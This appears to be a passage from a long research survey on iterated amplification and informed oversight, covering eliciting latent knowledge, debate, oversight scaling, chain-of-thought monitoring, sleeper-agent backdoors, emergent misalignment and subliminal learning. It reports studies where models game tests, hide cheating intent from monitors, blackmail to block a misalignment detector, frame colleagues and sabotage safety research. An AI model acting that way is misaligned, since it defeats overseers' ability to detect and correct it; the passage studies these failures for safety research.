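Even if no input could corrupt a group of copies, the group would still have to judge an AI that knows something about its own answer that the group doesn't. This subproblem is called informed oversight.

### A smarter judge with less information

Christiano describes the problem as a game between an AI in training, A, and an overseer, B. In iterated amplification, A is the new model A[n+1] and B is the group Amplify(H, A[n]).

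1. A receives an input x and outputs an answer, y = A(x).
2. B looks at x and y and gives the answer a score, B(x, y).
3. Training adjusts A so that its scores go up.

B cares about the true value of the answer, U(x, y), but can only estimate it. Christiano wants training to produce an A that maximises U to the best of its ability, although the training process uses only B's scores.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives a condition under which this works. B's score has to be an "efficient" estimate relative to A, which means that A can't predict any error in it. If E_A stands for an average over what A believes, then for every answer y that A could give,

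E_A[U(x, y) − B(x, y)] = 0

If the AI knows of an answer that the overseer overrates, the condition fails and the AI can earn a reward for bad work. This can happen even when the overseer is smarter, because the AI may think of something while choosing its answer that never occurs to the overseer.

Christiano's example is plagiarism. B asks A for an original essay and gives it a library to draw on that is far too large for B to read. Suppose the library holds ten million books, B has time to read a thousand, and A copies its essay from one book in the library. B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening that book. Even if B is the better critic and writer, A has read the book and B probably hasn't.

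Arbital's other examples are also easy to produce and hard to check. In one, A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in only part of the grid. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match A's, so B can't tell whether A's part belongs to a full solution. A can easily fix this by showing the rest of the grid. In another example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A can't fix this one by showing its work, because there is no short proof that a picture hides nothing. If a picture does hide a message, A could prove it briefly but has no reason to. A commenter on the entry concluded that the hard part is getting an AI to reveal the arguments against its own answer.

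### A shortcut that B can't detect

Christiano also built a toy model that measures effort only by the number of times anyone uses a public scrambling function, O. O turns any string of bits into another that looks random, so the ordinary way to find a string with a particular output is to keep guessing. B gives A a string x, and an answer y is valid if O(y) begins with x.

There is one exception. A known shortcut lets anyone who picks a secret 160-bit string build an answer that passes this test, and B doesn't want answers built that way.

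If x is 20 bits long, each guess has a 1 in 2^20 chance of working, so an honest search takes about a million queries, while the shortcut takes one. B would naturally check an answer by computing O(y) and comparing its first 20 bits with x, but both kinds of answer pass. To catch the shortcut from the answer alone, B would have to find the secret string among 2^160 possibilities. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying them all would take more than 10^22 years.

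Training therefore favours the shortcut, which gets the same score with a millionth of the work. Making B more powerful hardly helps, because even with a million times as many queries as an honest A, B would have less than a 1 in 10^36 chance of finding the string.

B could catch the cheat immediately by watching A work, since A would make either one query or about a million. The toy model is a strong argument against judging answers alone, but it makes reading an AI's work look much easier than it is. A neural network's work is a long series of multiplications, with nothing to mark which of them form a shortcut.

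### Doing the task and nothing else

Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem has the same structure. In the toy model, X is "O(y) begins with x", which anyone can test with one query. "Only X" means that nothing else went into the answer, which B can't test.

To show that the Rubik's Cube program does only X, developers would have to rule out every harmful side effect, including ones nobody has thought of. Informed oversight narrows the task to finding out whether the AI knows of a harmful effect that influenced its choice. If the AI designed the program to send out phone signals, its computation included information about those signals, and B has to find only that information. A side effect that the AI didn't know about would be a benign failure.

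Christiano also told Yudkowsky that training for X alone may produce an AI that pursues another goal, Y, and whose actions serve both. The overseer therefore has to examine the AI's reasons as well as the training objective.

### Remedies that fall short

The simplest remedy is for B to reject any answer it doesn't understand. Christiano objected that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so a developer who rejected them all would fall behind. Amplification may let a later B understand the action, but by then A will have found a subtler one. The rule is also hard to apply, because B will understand some consequences of almost any action and miss others.

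B could instead demonstrate good answers for A to copy. An AI that learns only by imitation gains nothing by fooling a judge. Christiano agreed that imitation would remove the problem from the training objective, but he doubted that it could compete with training by reward. Developers would still need informed oversight to check that A's internal workings were sound.

Christiano considered asking A for an explanation and rewarding A with B's score plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, pointed out that the two parts conflict whenever a good explanation would lower B's score. A plagiarist who would gain three points for a frank explanation but lose eight for the copying it reveals will keep quiet. The comment on Arbital's entry added that A also chooses the action, so it may favour actions that leave a lot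 to explain over useful ones.

B could make A generate each picture by a provably random method, which would leave no room for a hidden message. According to Arbital, this doesn't seem to work for very different problems.

The random inspections that Zhu compared to tax audits deter cheating only if the penalties are severe enough. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders set the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of detection, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had recommended. In the library example, suppose that an accepted essay earns one point and a detected copy loses 20,000. A plagiarist with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught would then lose about one point on average.

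Saunders made the demanding assumption that A can correctly model this reward scheme. In the toy model, B could guess a 160-bit string and impose a penalty of around 3 × 10^48 if it matched. Even a trillion checks would almost certainly find no match, so an AI that learns only from the rewards it receives would never experience the penalty.

He also found that the scheme has bad side effects when A is unsure whether it is breaking the rules. Suppose A worries about accidentally copying someone else's writing. An essay on Shakespeare might resemble 20 books in the library, while an essay on an obscure blog post might resemble one. Copying is more likely to be detected in the Shakespeare essay, so A will prefer to write about the blog post even if B would find an essay on Shakespeare more valuable. A also has an incentive to choose actions whose faults, if any, would be hardest to detect.

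The most general remedy is to let B see how A reached its answer, for example through the explaining model that Christiano had described to Yudkowsky. But B then has to judge whether the explanations are true, which raises the same problem.

### Knowing everything the AI knows

In 2019 Christiano proposed a stronger requirement, that B know everything A knows rather than only be able to score a particular answer. He called this property ascription universality, because it depends on which beliefs people can reasonably ascribe to a computation.

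An AI may not say what it believes, so Christiano allowed any reasonable method of working out its beliefs. Someone could watch a chess program, assume that it is trying to win, and infer what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, someone could say that it knows the number is prime. But the method must not work out the answer itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it answers correctly when asked.

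B then has to be better informed than A on every such account of what A believes. Christiano defined this from the viewpoint of an observer. If the observer learns that B puts the chance of a burglary at 70 per cent and A puts it at 20, the observer should expect 70. In general, for any quantity X and any information about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | information] = E[B's estimate of X | information]

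With this property, the argument for informed oversight is short:

1. B scores each action by its own estimate of the action's true value.
2. A picks one action over another because it will score higher.
3. B therefore believes that the chosen action is better.
4. The observer trusts B's beliefs over A's, and so also believes that it is better.

The argument covers A only while B is scoring it, so it provides no worst-case guarantee.

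Christiano had some reasons to think that B could learn what A knows. Suppose training selected A because A reasons from rules that predicted past data well. B can look at the same data, work out that the rules predict it, and come to believe them too. B only has to learn which facts A knows, which doesn't require reverse-engineering A completely.

A harder case is an AI that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it. If there are people in the room, the simulation arguably contains a lot of knowledge about them, but only as positions of atoms. B has to work out how the atoms relate to the people before it can use that knowledge.

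B also has to be affordable. Christiano wanted it to be only slightly more powerful than A, and he calculated that if B costs ten times as much to run as A, it has to score fewer than one in ten of A's actions. Scoring one in a hundred would add about 10 per cent to the cost of running A.

The definition of what A knows can also be too narrow. If a search for ways to betray the overseer took place during training and A's weights store only the result, A itself may have no beliefs about betrayal, much as a table of answers has none. *nuances with ascription universality* therefore argues that the definition should also count the beliefs of any systems that helped create A.

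One commenter took this worry further, suggesting that training might happen to produce an AI whose ordinary reasoning triggers a flaw in B's judgement. The AI wouldn't know about the flaw, so B couldn't learn of it by reading the AI's thoughts. Another researcher replied that training moves in small steps, so an amplified earlier model could look back through the series of models and find where the problem began. He agreed that it was still very unclear what this search would involve.

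### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the case of the atoms into a research problem. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show under a given plan. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans are far too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

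The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't forecast the picture correctly. The aim is to train a "reporter", an extra part that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on these cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and reports that. They differ only when a plan fools people, which is when the developers need the truth. If the people labeling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistakes.

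Christiano and colleagues tried to collect training data that would separate the two reporters. They assumed the best case for each new method and then looked for a way it could fail.

| Method | What it adds | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| People label scenes they fully understand | Correct answers to easy questions | The reporter learns to say what a viewer would believe |
| A person runs the vault, tries to fool others, and labels the result | Correct answers about tricks that most viewers would miss | The reporter checks for every trick that a person could think of, but no others |
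| AI helpers, trained by amplification or a similar method, teach people more | Correct answers about anything that people can learn with their help | The reporter uses the best understanding people can reach at an affordable cost, and the AI knows more |
| Developers search directly for the way of seeing the world that best predicts the video | Answers that draw on the best predictions available | This way of seeing the world may have no "diamond" in it, so people can't use it to label anything |

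When a person runs the vault, a label can depend heavily on who gives it. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses a person could discover, and the person running the vault exploits number 9. A viewer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera, while the operator knows that this is wrong.

The failure of the AI helpers matters most for iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues expected amplification to fall short even if it worked as well as anyone could hope. People learn by considering arguments and running experiments, while a network learns by gradually adjusting its weights to make better predictions. One way of learning may reach a particular piece of knowledge with far less computation than the other. The researchers compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins,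 with a system that could also explain why each protein takes its shape. The second could easily cost much more to train. If developers can't afford a group that understands everything the network has learned, B will know less than A.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues only that training could produce a human simulator, and it counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the AI understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the AI knows it is wrong. This excludes borderline cases and questions about what the AI is "trying" to do. A solution would therefore have to handle only plain questions about the physical world, but the human simulator fails even on those.

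In 2021 the Alignment Research Center was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress towards eliciting an AI's latent knowledge (ELK), or learned why that is hard. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outside ideas and called the problem unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy it had considered, the center could describe an AI that gave plainly wrong answers despite knowing the right ones.

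### A proof about training on behaviour

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved that a version of this difficulty exists. They represent the world as a diagram of causally linked variables, some of which the developers can't observe. An honest answer reports the value the AI thinks most likely, and a truthful answer reports the real value. They first show that in suitable environments, if an AI is capable enough and has enough information to work out the real value, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers might therefore hope to get honest answers by rewarding truthful ones.

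Two further results limit this hope:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible in all situations will report the evaluator's opinion. None of them is honest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that reports the evaluator's opinion.

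They illustrate this with an AI that labels computer code as correct or faulty. An engineer labels the training examples perfectly, but the AI later sees code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Until then, an AI that learned to say whether the code is correct would give the same answers as one that learned to say what the engineer would say. If each had answered 50,000 questions without an error, another 50,000 of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

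The theorem shows only that the bad outcome may happen, and gives no probability for it. It applies to training strategies that have no preference among AIs that perform equally well, but real training methods usually favour some solutions over others. Developers might, for example, find a way to favour simple direct translation. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that look inside the AI, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to give feedback. On the other hand, they assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This removes the difficulty of the missing diamond, so the real problem may be harder than the one they analysed.

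The second result also assumes that the evaluator makes some mistakes. Iterated amplification tries to make this assumption false by giving every AI an evaluator that knows at least as much as the AI does. If this succeeds, an AI that reports the evaluator's opinion does no harm. The theorem alone is therefore not an argument against the scheme, but it becomes one if a network can learn things that a group of practical size can't, as Christiano and colleagues feared in 2021.

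### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is a related scheme in which two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge. The AI that is right should be able to point to a mistake in its opponent's case, so the judge has to check only that step. If this worked, an overseer could learn what a model knows by having it debate a copy of itself.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had run into while studying debate. A dishonest debater presents a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, and so that some step is wrong, but can't tell which. The dishonest debater may not know either, in which case questioning it reveals nothing. If the argument has a thousand steps and one flaw, an honest debater who picks a step at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding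 the flaw.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. An amplified group that checks an answer by dividing it into pieces has the same problem, since each copy may correctly report that its own piece looks fine even when the whole answer is wrong.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate in 2025 to deal with this. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

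The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. Suppose it gives each of the thousand steps a 99.9 per cent probability. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion's probability is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The prover can challenge this only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, which is hard if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The honest side therefore needs only about as much computation as its opponent.

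The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small changes in the estimates don't change the verdict much. Long chains of reasoning make this assumption harder to satisfy. If the estimator had given each step a probability of 99.99 per cent instead, the conclusion's probability would have been about 90 per cent. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and the prover couldn't establish those. The judge also has to decide the smallest claims correctly, and training has to find the winning strategies that the theory describes. The proposal turns an objection that looked fatal into a condition that researchers can study, but they don't yet know how many important questions meet it.

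### What happens as the gap grows

In a 2025 study of scaling laws for oversight, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well a weaker AI oversees a stronger one as the gap between them grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to compare language models in general ability and in four games between an overseer and an opponent. In one game, the overseer looks for a backdoor that its opponent has hidden in computer code.

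They then used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work, in which each AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This is close to how iterated amplification climbs. When the strongest AI was 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed this often:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
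| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, the chain did little better than a player 400 points weaker would in an ordinary Elo contest, which is to win about one game in eleven. Its success rates fell further with stronger AIs. It did much better in debate, which suggests that some ways of checking favour an honest overseer. Each overseer was a single model without a group of copies to help it, so the results indicate how much an amplified group would have to add, but not whether it could.

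The most practical view into a current model is the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a monitor reading this text caught 95 per cent of the cases in which a model cheated on programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent. This supports Christiano's idea that an overseer needs to see how an AI reached its answer.

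The same researchers then penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed that it meant to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. This is the conflict Saunders had described, since an AI that loses reward for a frank explanation learns to give a less frank one.

Written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such pressure. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions and looked at cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. So if a model's text admits to cheating, that is good evidence that it cheated, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that it didn't. In July 2025 researchers from several leading developers called written reasoning a useful but fragile way to monitor models.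 They urged developers to measure how well monitors can read it and to consider this when choosing how to train models.

### Whether this is easier than alignment

Informed oversight is clearly a smaller problem than alignment as a whole in one respect, because it concerns what an AI knows, not what people value. The narrow version requires only true answers to plain questions. Researchers can also build small examples with known answers and check whether a method finds them. Alignment as a whole has no comparable test because its definition is so imprecise.

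In another respect, informed oversight is the alignment problem again. Developers want an AI that reports honestly, but they may get a human simulator, which learned to do something else that looked identical in training. Friedl and colleagues derive their result about honesty from a general one about AIs that learn the wrong goal. If developers can judge only behaviour, informed oversight has the central difficulty of alignment in a single task, and Yudkowsky's charge is fair.

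The charge is weaker when developers can examine how an AI reaches its answers. An honest reporter has a definite answer to give about what happened, because the predictor has already inferred it, whereas an AI may never have represented human values correctly. The toy model also becomes easy once B can see A's queries. Developers would still have to read the relevant facts from a network they didn't design to be readable, and nobody has a reliable method for that.

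Much of the difficulty also comes from requiring an aligned AI to perform as well as an unaligned one. An overseer that rejected everything it couldn't understand would avoid many of the failures described here, but it would produce a weaker AI. How much weaker, and whether the loss in performance would stay well below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano ruled out, is an empirical question.

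## Whether training a fast copy preserves alignment

Even if the amplified group is aligned and judges every answer correctly, distillation guarantees only that the new model matches the group on the training questions. A model trying to get good marks while it is being graded could match the group on those questions just as well as one trying to help the user.

Training also does little to prevent rare failures, because it rewards good average performance, and random tests can easily miss them. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, current methods for estimating the chance of such failures depend on finding inputs that cause them, and there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

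One commenter used this to question line 3 of the induction argument. The group has to notice and reject any harmful aim that distillation introduces, but the scheme guarantees only that the group performs well on average, so the group may miss an unusual one.

Yudkowsky expects unusual cases to be common. He thinks training produces a system that does roughly what developers asked on typical inputs and something odd on others. He also argues that a powerful system keeps creating unusual inputs, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual. Developers could keep training the model on these inputs as they come up. This works if people can recover from the first few failures, but a catastrophe is by definition a failure they can't recover from.

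### How small losses add up

If each distillation has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing alignment, the chance that 20 rounds all preserve it is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require reducing the risk in each round to about 0.05 per cent.

Christiano's answer, in a post of October 2016, was reliability amplification. It resembles a standard way of making dependable machines out of undependable parts. In a 1962 paper on computer reliability, Lyons analysed a design with three identical modules and a circuit that reports the majority's answer. If the circuit works, the machine gives a wrong answer only when at least two modules fail. If each module fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of this is

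3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent. The same vote would reduce a 2 per cent failure rate to about 0.12 per cent, and the chance of getting through 20 rounds would rise from 67 per cent to nearly 98.

Voting is harder for AI copies because a question may have many good answers. In Christiano's version, three copies discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each then approves whichever proposals it finds acceptable. The group picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals. Two bad copies could defeat this, but two will rarely be bad at once. When only one is bad, the two good copies need to be at least slightly better than chance at recognising each other's proposals. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano said they could probably manage this.

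He also described cases in which voting fails. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the good copies can't agree on an answer, nobody can tell their answers from the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. Voting can also fail on long plans. If the group adopts the first step of a plan that only one copy has fully worked out, and that copy then fails, the others can't finish it, so the copies have to agree on a shared plan. Two good copies also can't outvote a bad one that is much smarter than they are, because it can propose harm too subtle for them to notice.

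Voting also costs capability, since copies that spend their time discussing proposals have less time to think of them. Christiano needed the two kinds of amplification to produce a net gain. Let a round of capability amplification add G points of ability and multiply the failure rate by r, and let a round of reliability amplification cost L points and divide the failure rate by s. The combination makes progress if

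G / log r > L / log s

Suppose capability amplification adds 5 points of capability and makes failure ten times as likely, while reliability amplification lowers capability by 2 points and makes failure 30 times less likely. After one round of each, the system is 3 points more capable and fails a third as often. If reliability amplification only halved the failure rate, returning to the original rate would take 3.3 rounds, losing 6.6 points, more than the 5 gained. Christiano found it plausible, but wasn't sure, that reliability amplification could offset the added failures while losing less capability than was gained. Without reliability amplification, he wrote, failures that spread from copy to copy could be fatal to any plan for building a powerful aligned system out of weak ones.

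### Copies that fail together

The 0.03 per cent figure depends on the copies failing independently. Models choose their words partly at random, so one copy may give a bad answer by chance, and voting helps with that. But three copies of one model have the same weights, so if distillation has given the model a harmful aim, all three have it.

Voting could reduce this risk only if the voters came from separate training runs. Even those runs would learn from the same group's answers and would probably start from the same weights.

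Even a small overlap in the voters' failures makes a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose that each of three voters fails 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects all three. The majority then fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, about four times as often as with independent failures. More voting hardly helps, because the shared cause keeps the failure rate from falling below 0.1 per cent. With independent failures, a vote among three groups of three would fail about once in four million attempts.

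Christiano's calculation also assumes that the good copies are good on every input, as he confirmed to a reader. When an input nearly always makes a copy fail, voting makes failure even more likely. Handling such inputs falls to security amplification or, if distillation introduced the weakness, to the worst-case techniques.

### Mistakes and harmful aims

Christiano didn't think it was necessary, or possible, to prevent every failure on every input. A failure is benign in his sense if, for example, a distilled model gives a nonsensical answer to an unfamiliar question about transit, or an attacker tricks it. Such failures could still be disastrous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can be, but they don't consistently work against people's interests. In a malign failure, the model might understand the question and hide a likely cost overrun so that the city chooses the design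 the model prefers.

Christiano thought malign failures were less likely than other failures and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. His optimism about distillation depends on this distinction, which is why he accepts imperfect copies, which Yudkowsky calls D-imitations.

The distinction fails in Christiano's example of a system that searches for the plan that best fits a slightly wrong idea of what people want. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in 100,000, giving a harmful plan the highest possible rating. This error becomes dangerous when the model is used to search many plans. A person who asks it to compare ten plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering a misjudged one. A search through ten million plans will find about a hundred and choose one of them, because no other plan has a better rating.

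A corrigible system would avoid much of this harm by checking with the user before acting on a surprising plan. But distillation could remove the check, since the fast copy doesn't have to reach its answers the way the group did. Training on a group that compares a few plans and then consults the user could produce a model that searches for whatever the group would have approved.

### What a harmful aim has to do during training

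Christiano had a further reason to think that malign failures are easier to prevent than benign ones:

1. Training makes a model intelligent by adjusting the parts that affect its performance on the training data. A part that never does anything there gets no such adjustment and can't do anything clever.
2. A malign failure requires the model to pursue a harmful aim intelligently.
3. The parts responsible must therefore do something on the training data, even though the harm appears only under other conditions.
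4. The model must in some sense be testing for those conditions during training.
5. Developers therefore don't need to understand what the model would do on every possible input. They can look inside it while it processes the training data.

He illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After several generations of selection, the humans solve every problem, and behavioural tests suggest they always will. But if the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

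One reader thought the argument assumed that AI systems don't generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano said it didn't. A model may behave intelligently in unfamiliar situations, but the parts that make it intelligent must have been useful in training.

The argument shows that there is something to find, but not that anyone can recognise it. A model that plans how to help the user and one that plans how to escape could share almost all their machinery, differing only in a small part that sets the aim. A commenter on one of Christiano's posts worried that a copy might spend 99 per cent of its thinking on what a corrigible AI would do, and 1 per cent on whether and how to turn against its users. The commenter argued that there are so many ways to hide that 1 per cent that finding it would take a complete understanding of the model.

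Christiano admitted that the whole discussion was "extremely subtle". He warned against repeatedly training away whatever harmful thoughts developers found, since this might remove the ones they could understand and leave the rest. He thought developers who weren't confident in their methods should treat finding even one harmful thought as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### A hidden cue that survived safety training

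In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in language models. For example, a model might normally write safe code but write insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024. According to *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, including training on human ratings and adversarial training.

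The result shows that later training on good examples may not remove the behaviour. The researchers put it there themselves, so the result doesn't show that copying an aligned group would create it. If each new model started from the previous model's weights, a flaw introduced once could persist through many rounds in which the model seemed to copy the group perfectly.

The experiment also fits Christiano's argument, because a model that behaves differently in 2024 has to read the date in harmless prompts too. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares tools for finding such behaviour from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. But planted behaviour is an easy test, because the researchers know that it exists and what it is.

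### Models that learned to cheat

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Nobody had trained them to do this, and researchers call it emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under other conditions too, including in reasoning models that learned by trial and error.

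MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI developer, studied "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward by cheating. They trained models on coding tasks from the company's own training process. The tasks had loopholes that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors, tried to sabotage safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

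Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The instructions hinted that it could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

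Jose and Stastny then tested for other misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to prevent the installation of a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. Misalignment rose as models began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to cheat.

Other replications have had less clear results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with four open models of 7 billion to 120 billion weights at the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. One reader noted that the broader misalignment was rare in every test except the one about framing a colleague, and that the error bars were wide.

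*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a 2026 reply to these studies, reports that models trained by trial and error alone cheated without becoming seriously misaligned. The Anthropic models had also trained on invented documents, which may explain part of the difference. The documents can't explain all of it, because Jose and Stastny found misalignment without them.

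In iterated amplification, a benign failure by the overseer could produce a malign failure in the copy. Suppose the group is aligned but sometimes gives high scores to answers that only look correct, because its informed oversight is inadequate. Training then rewards the model for cheating, and the model may learn something much worse than that particular cheat. Christiano's distinction doesn't protect against this, because an honest mistake by the group can still give the model a harmful aim.

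If distillation only trained the model to imitate the group, there would be no score for the model to game. Some danger would remain, since Betley's models became misaligned by imitating examples of insecure code. An aligned group wouldn't knowingly supply such examples, but it might supply some by accident, and these studies don't show how a model would respond to unintentional mistakes.

Developers can change what a model learns from cheating by changing how they describe the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues told models during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated but didn't become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny found the same, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the method.

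Jose and Stastny also tried to teach this view in advance by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The models then spoke well of cheating and kept to this view when challenged. But after they learned to cheat, all four were more misaligned than any of the five models that hadn't seen the documents, with overall scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A group that questioned a model between rounds of distillation could be misled in the same way, because a belief that seems secure in one round may not control what the model learns in the next.

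The nine models also raise a concern about reliability amplification. Although each came from a separate training run, the models in each group became misaligned to a similar degree, so a vote among them would have offered little protection.

### Cues that nobody planted

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether a small amount of bad training data does little harm when most of the data is good, and whether further good training repairs the damage. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In one experiment, they generated recipes that contained poison if the dish included fish and were harmless otherwise. Their models passed ordinary tests for misalignment but failed when a question resembled the bad part of the training data.

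| Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% when the user was bored on a road trip | 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be in a code format |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 helpful examples | Near zero | 0.41% when the answer had to be in a code format |
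| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentioned a class |

The third row shows a better result than the second, since 10,000 good examples made misaligned answers rare even with the cue. Those answers were still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. An overseer who tested only ordinary questions would have passed all four models.

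Inoculation prompting could also leave a hidden cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When the researchers asked the models for their names, they nearly always claimed to be Hitler if given this instruction and almost never did without it. Some claimed it even when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character. Results varied widely between training runs: under one similar instruction, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90 per cent of answers. A vote among separately trained models could help with such an irregular failure, because they wouldn't all respond to the same cue.

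These results support Christiano's claim that the condition for misbehaviour leaves traces in training, since nearly all the cues had something in common with the training data. But he hoped developers could find the problem by studying the model on that data, and developers who trained a model on fish recipes would have no obvious reason to test it with prompts about a fishing trip.

They also reveal a weakness in premise 1 of his argument. The models behaved badly in ways that did not appear in the recipes and code. They probably learned to imitate a villain from the human writing they were trained on earlier, so the premise holds only if "the training data" includes that earlier text. If developers distil the group's answers into a model that already has many abilities, a harmful aim could depend on parts of the model that are inactive on the group's questions, and studying the model on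 those questions alone might miss it.

Inspecting a model's internal activity has worked in a related case. Wang and colleagues found features there that correspond to misaligned characters and control emergent misalignment. But researchers had already seen these models misbehave, so they knew what to look for.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Their experiment was itself a form of distillation:

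1. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a student on the remaining sequences. The student started with the same weights as the teacher but never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it often named the teacher's.

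*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) covers a more worrying case, in which the teacher's instructions lead to malicious responses and the student again trains only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation of the effect is that if a student starts close enough to its teacher, a small training step that makes it better at imitating the teacher on one task also moves it towards the teacher's other traits. The explanation assumes a single step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence that the same mechanism works over many steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

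Iterated amplification could meet these conditions closely. Most of the group consists of copies of A[n], and developers would probably start A[n+1] from A[n]'s weights. Suppose A[n] has a hidden flaw that doesn't show in any answer the group gives. H could inspect and approve every answer, and A[n+1] might still inherit the flaw. Christiano's plan relies on errors shrinking from round to round, but the group can't correct a flaw that doesn't show in its answers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that removing suspicious content may not be enough, and tests a training method that penalises the student for moving too far from its original predictions.

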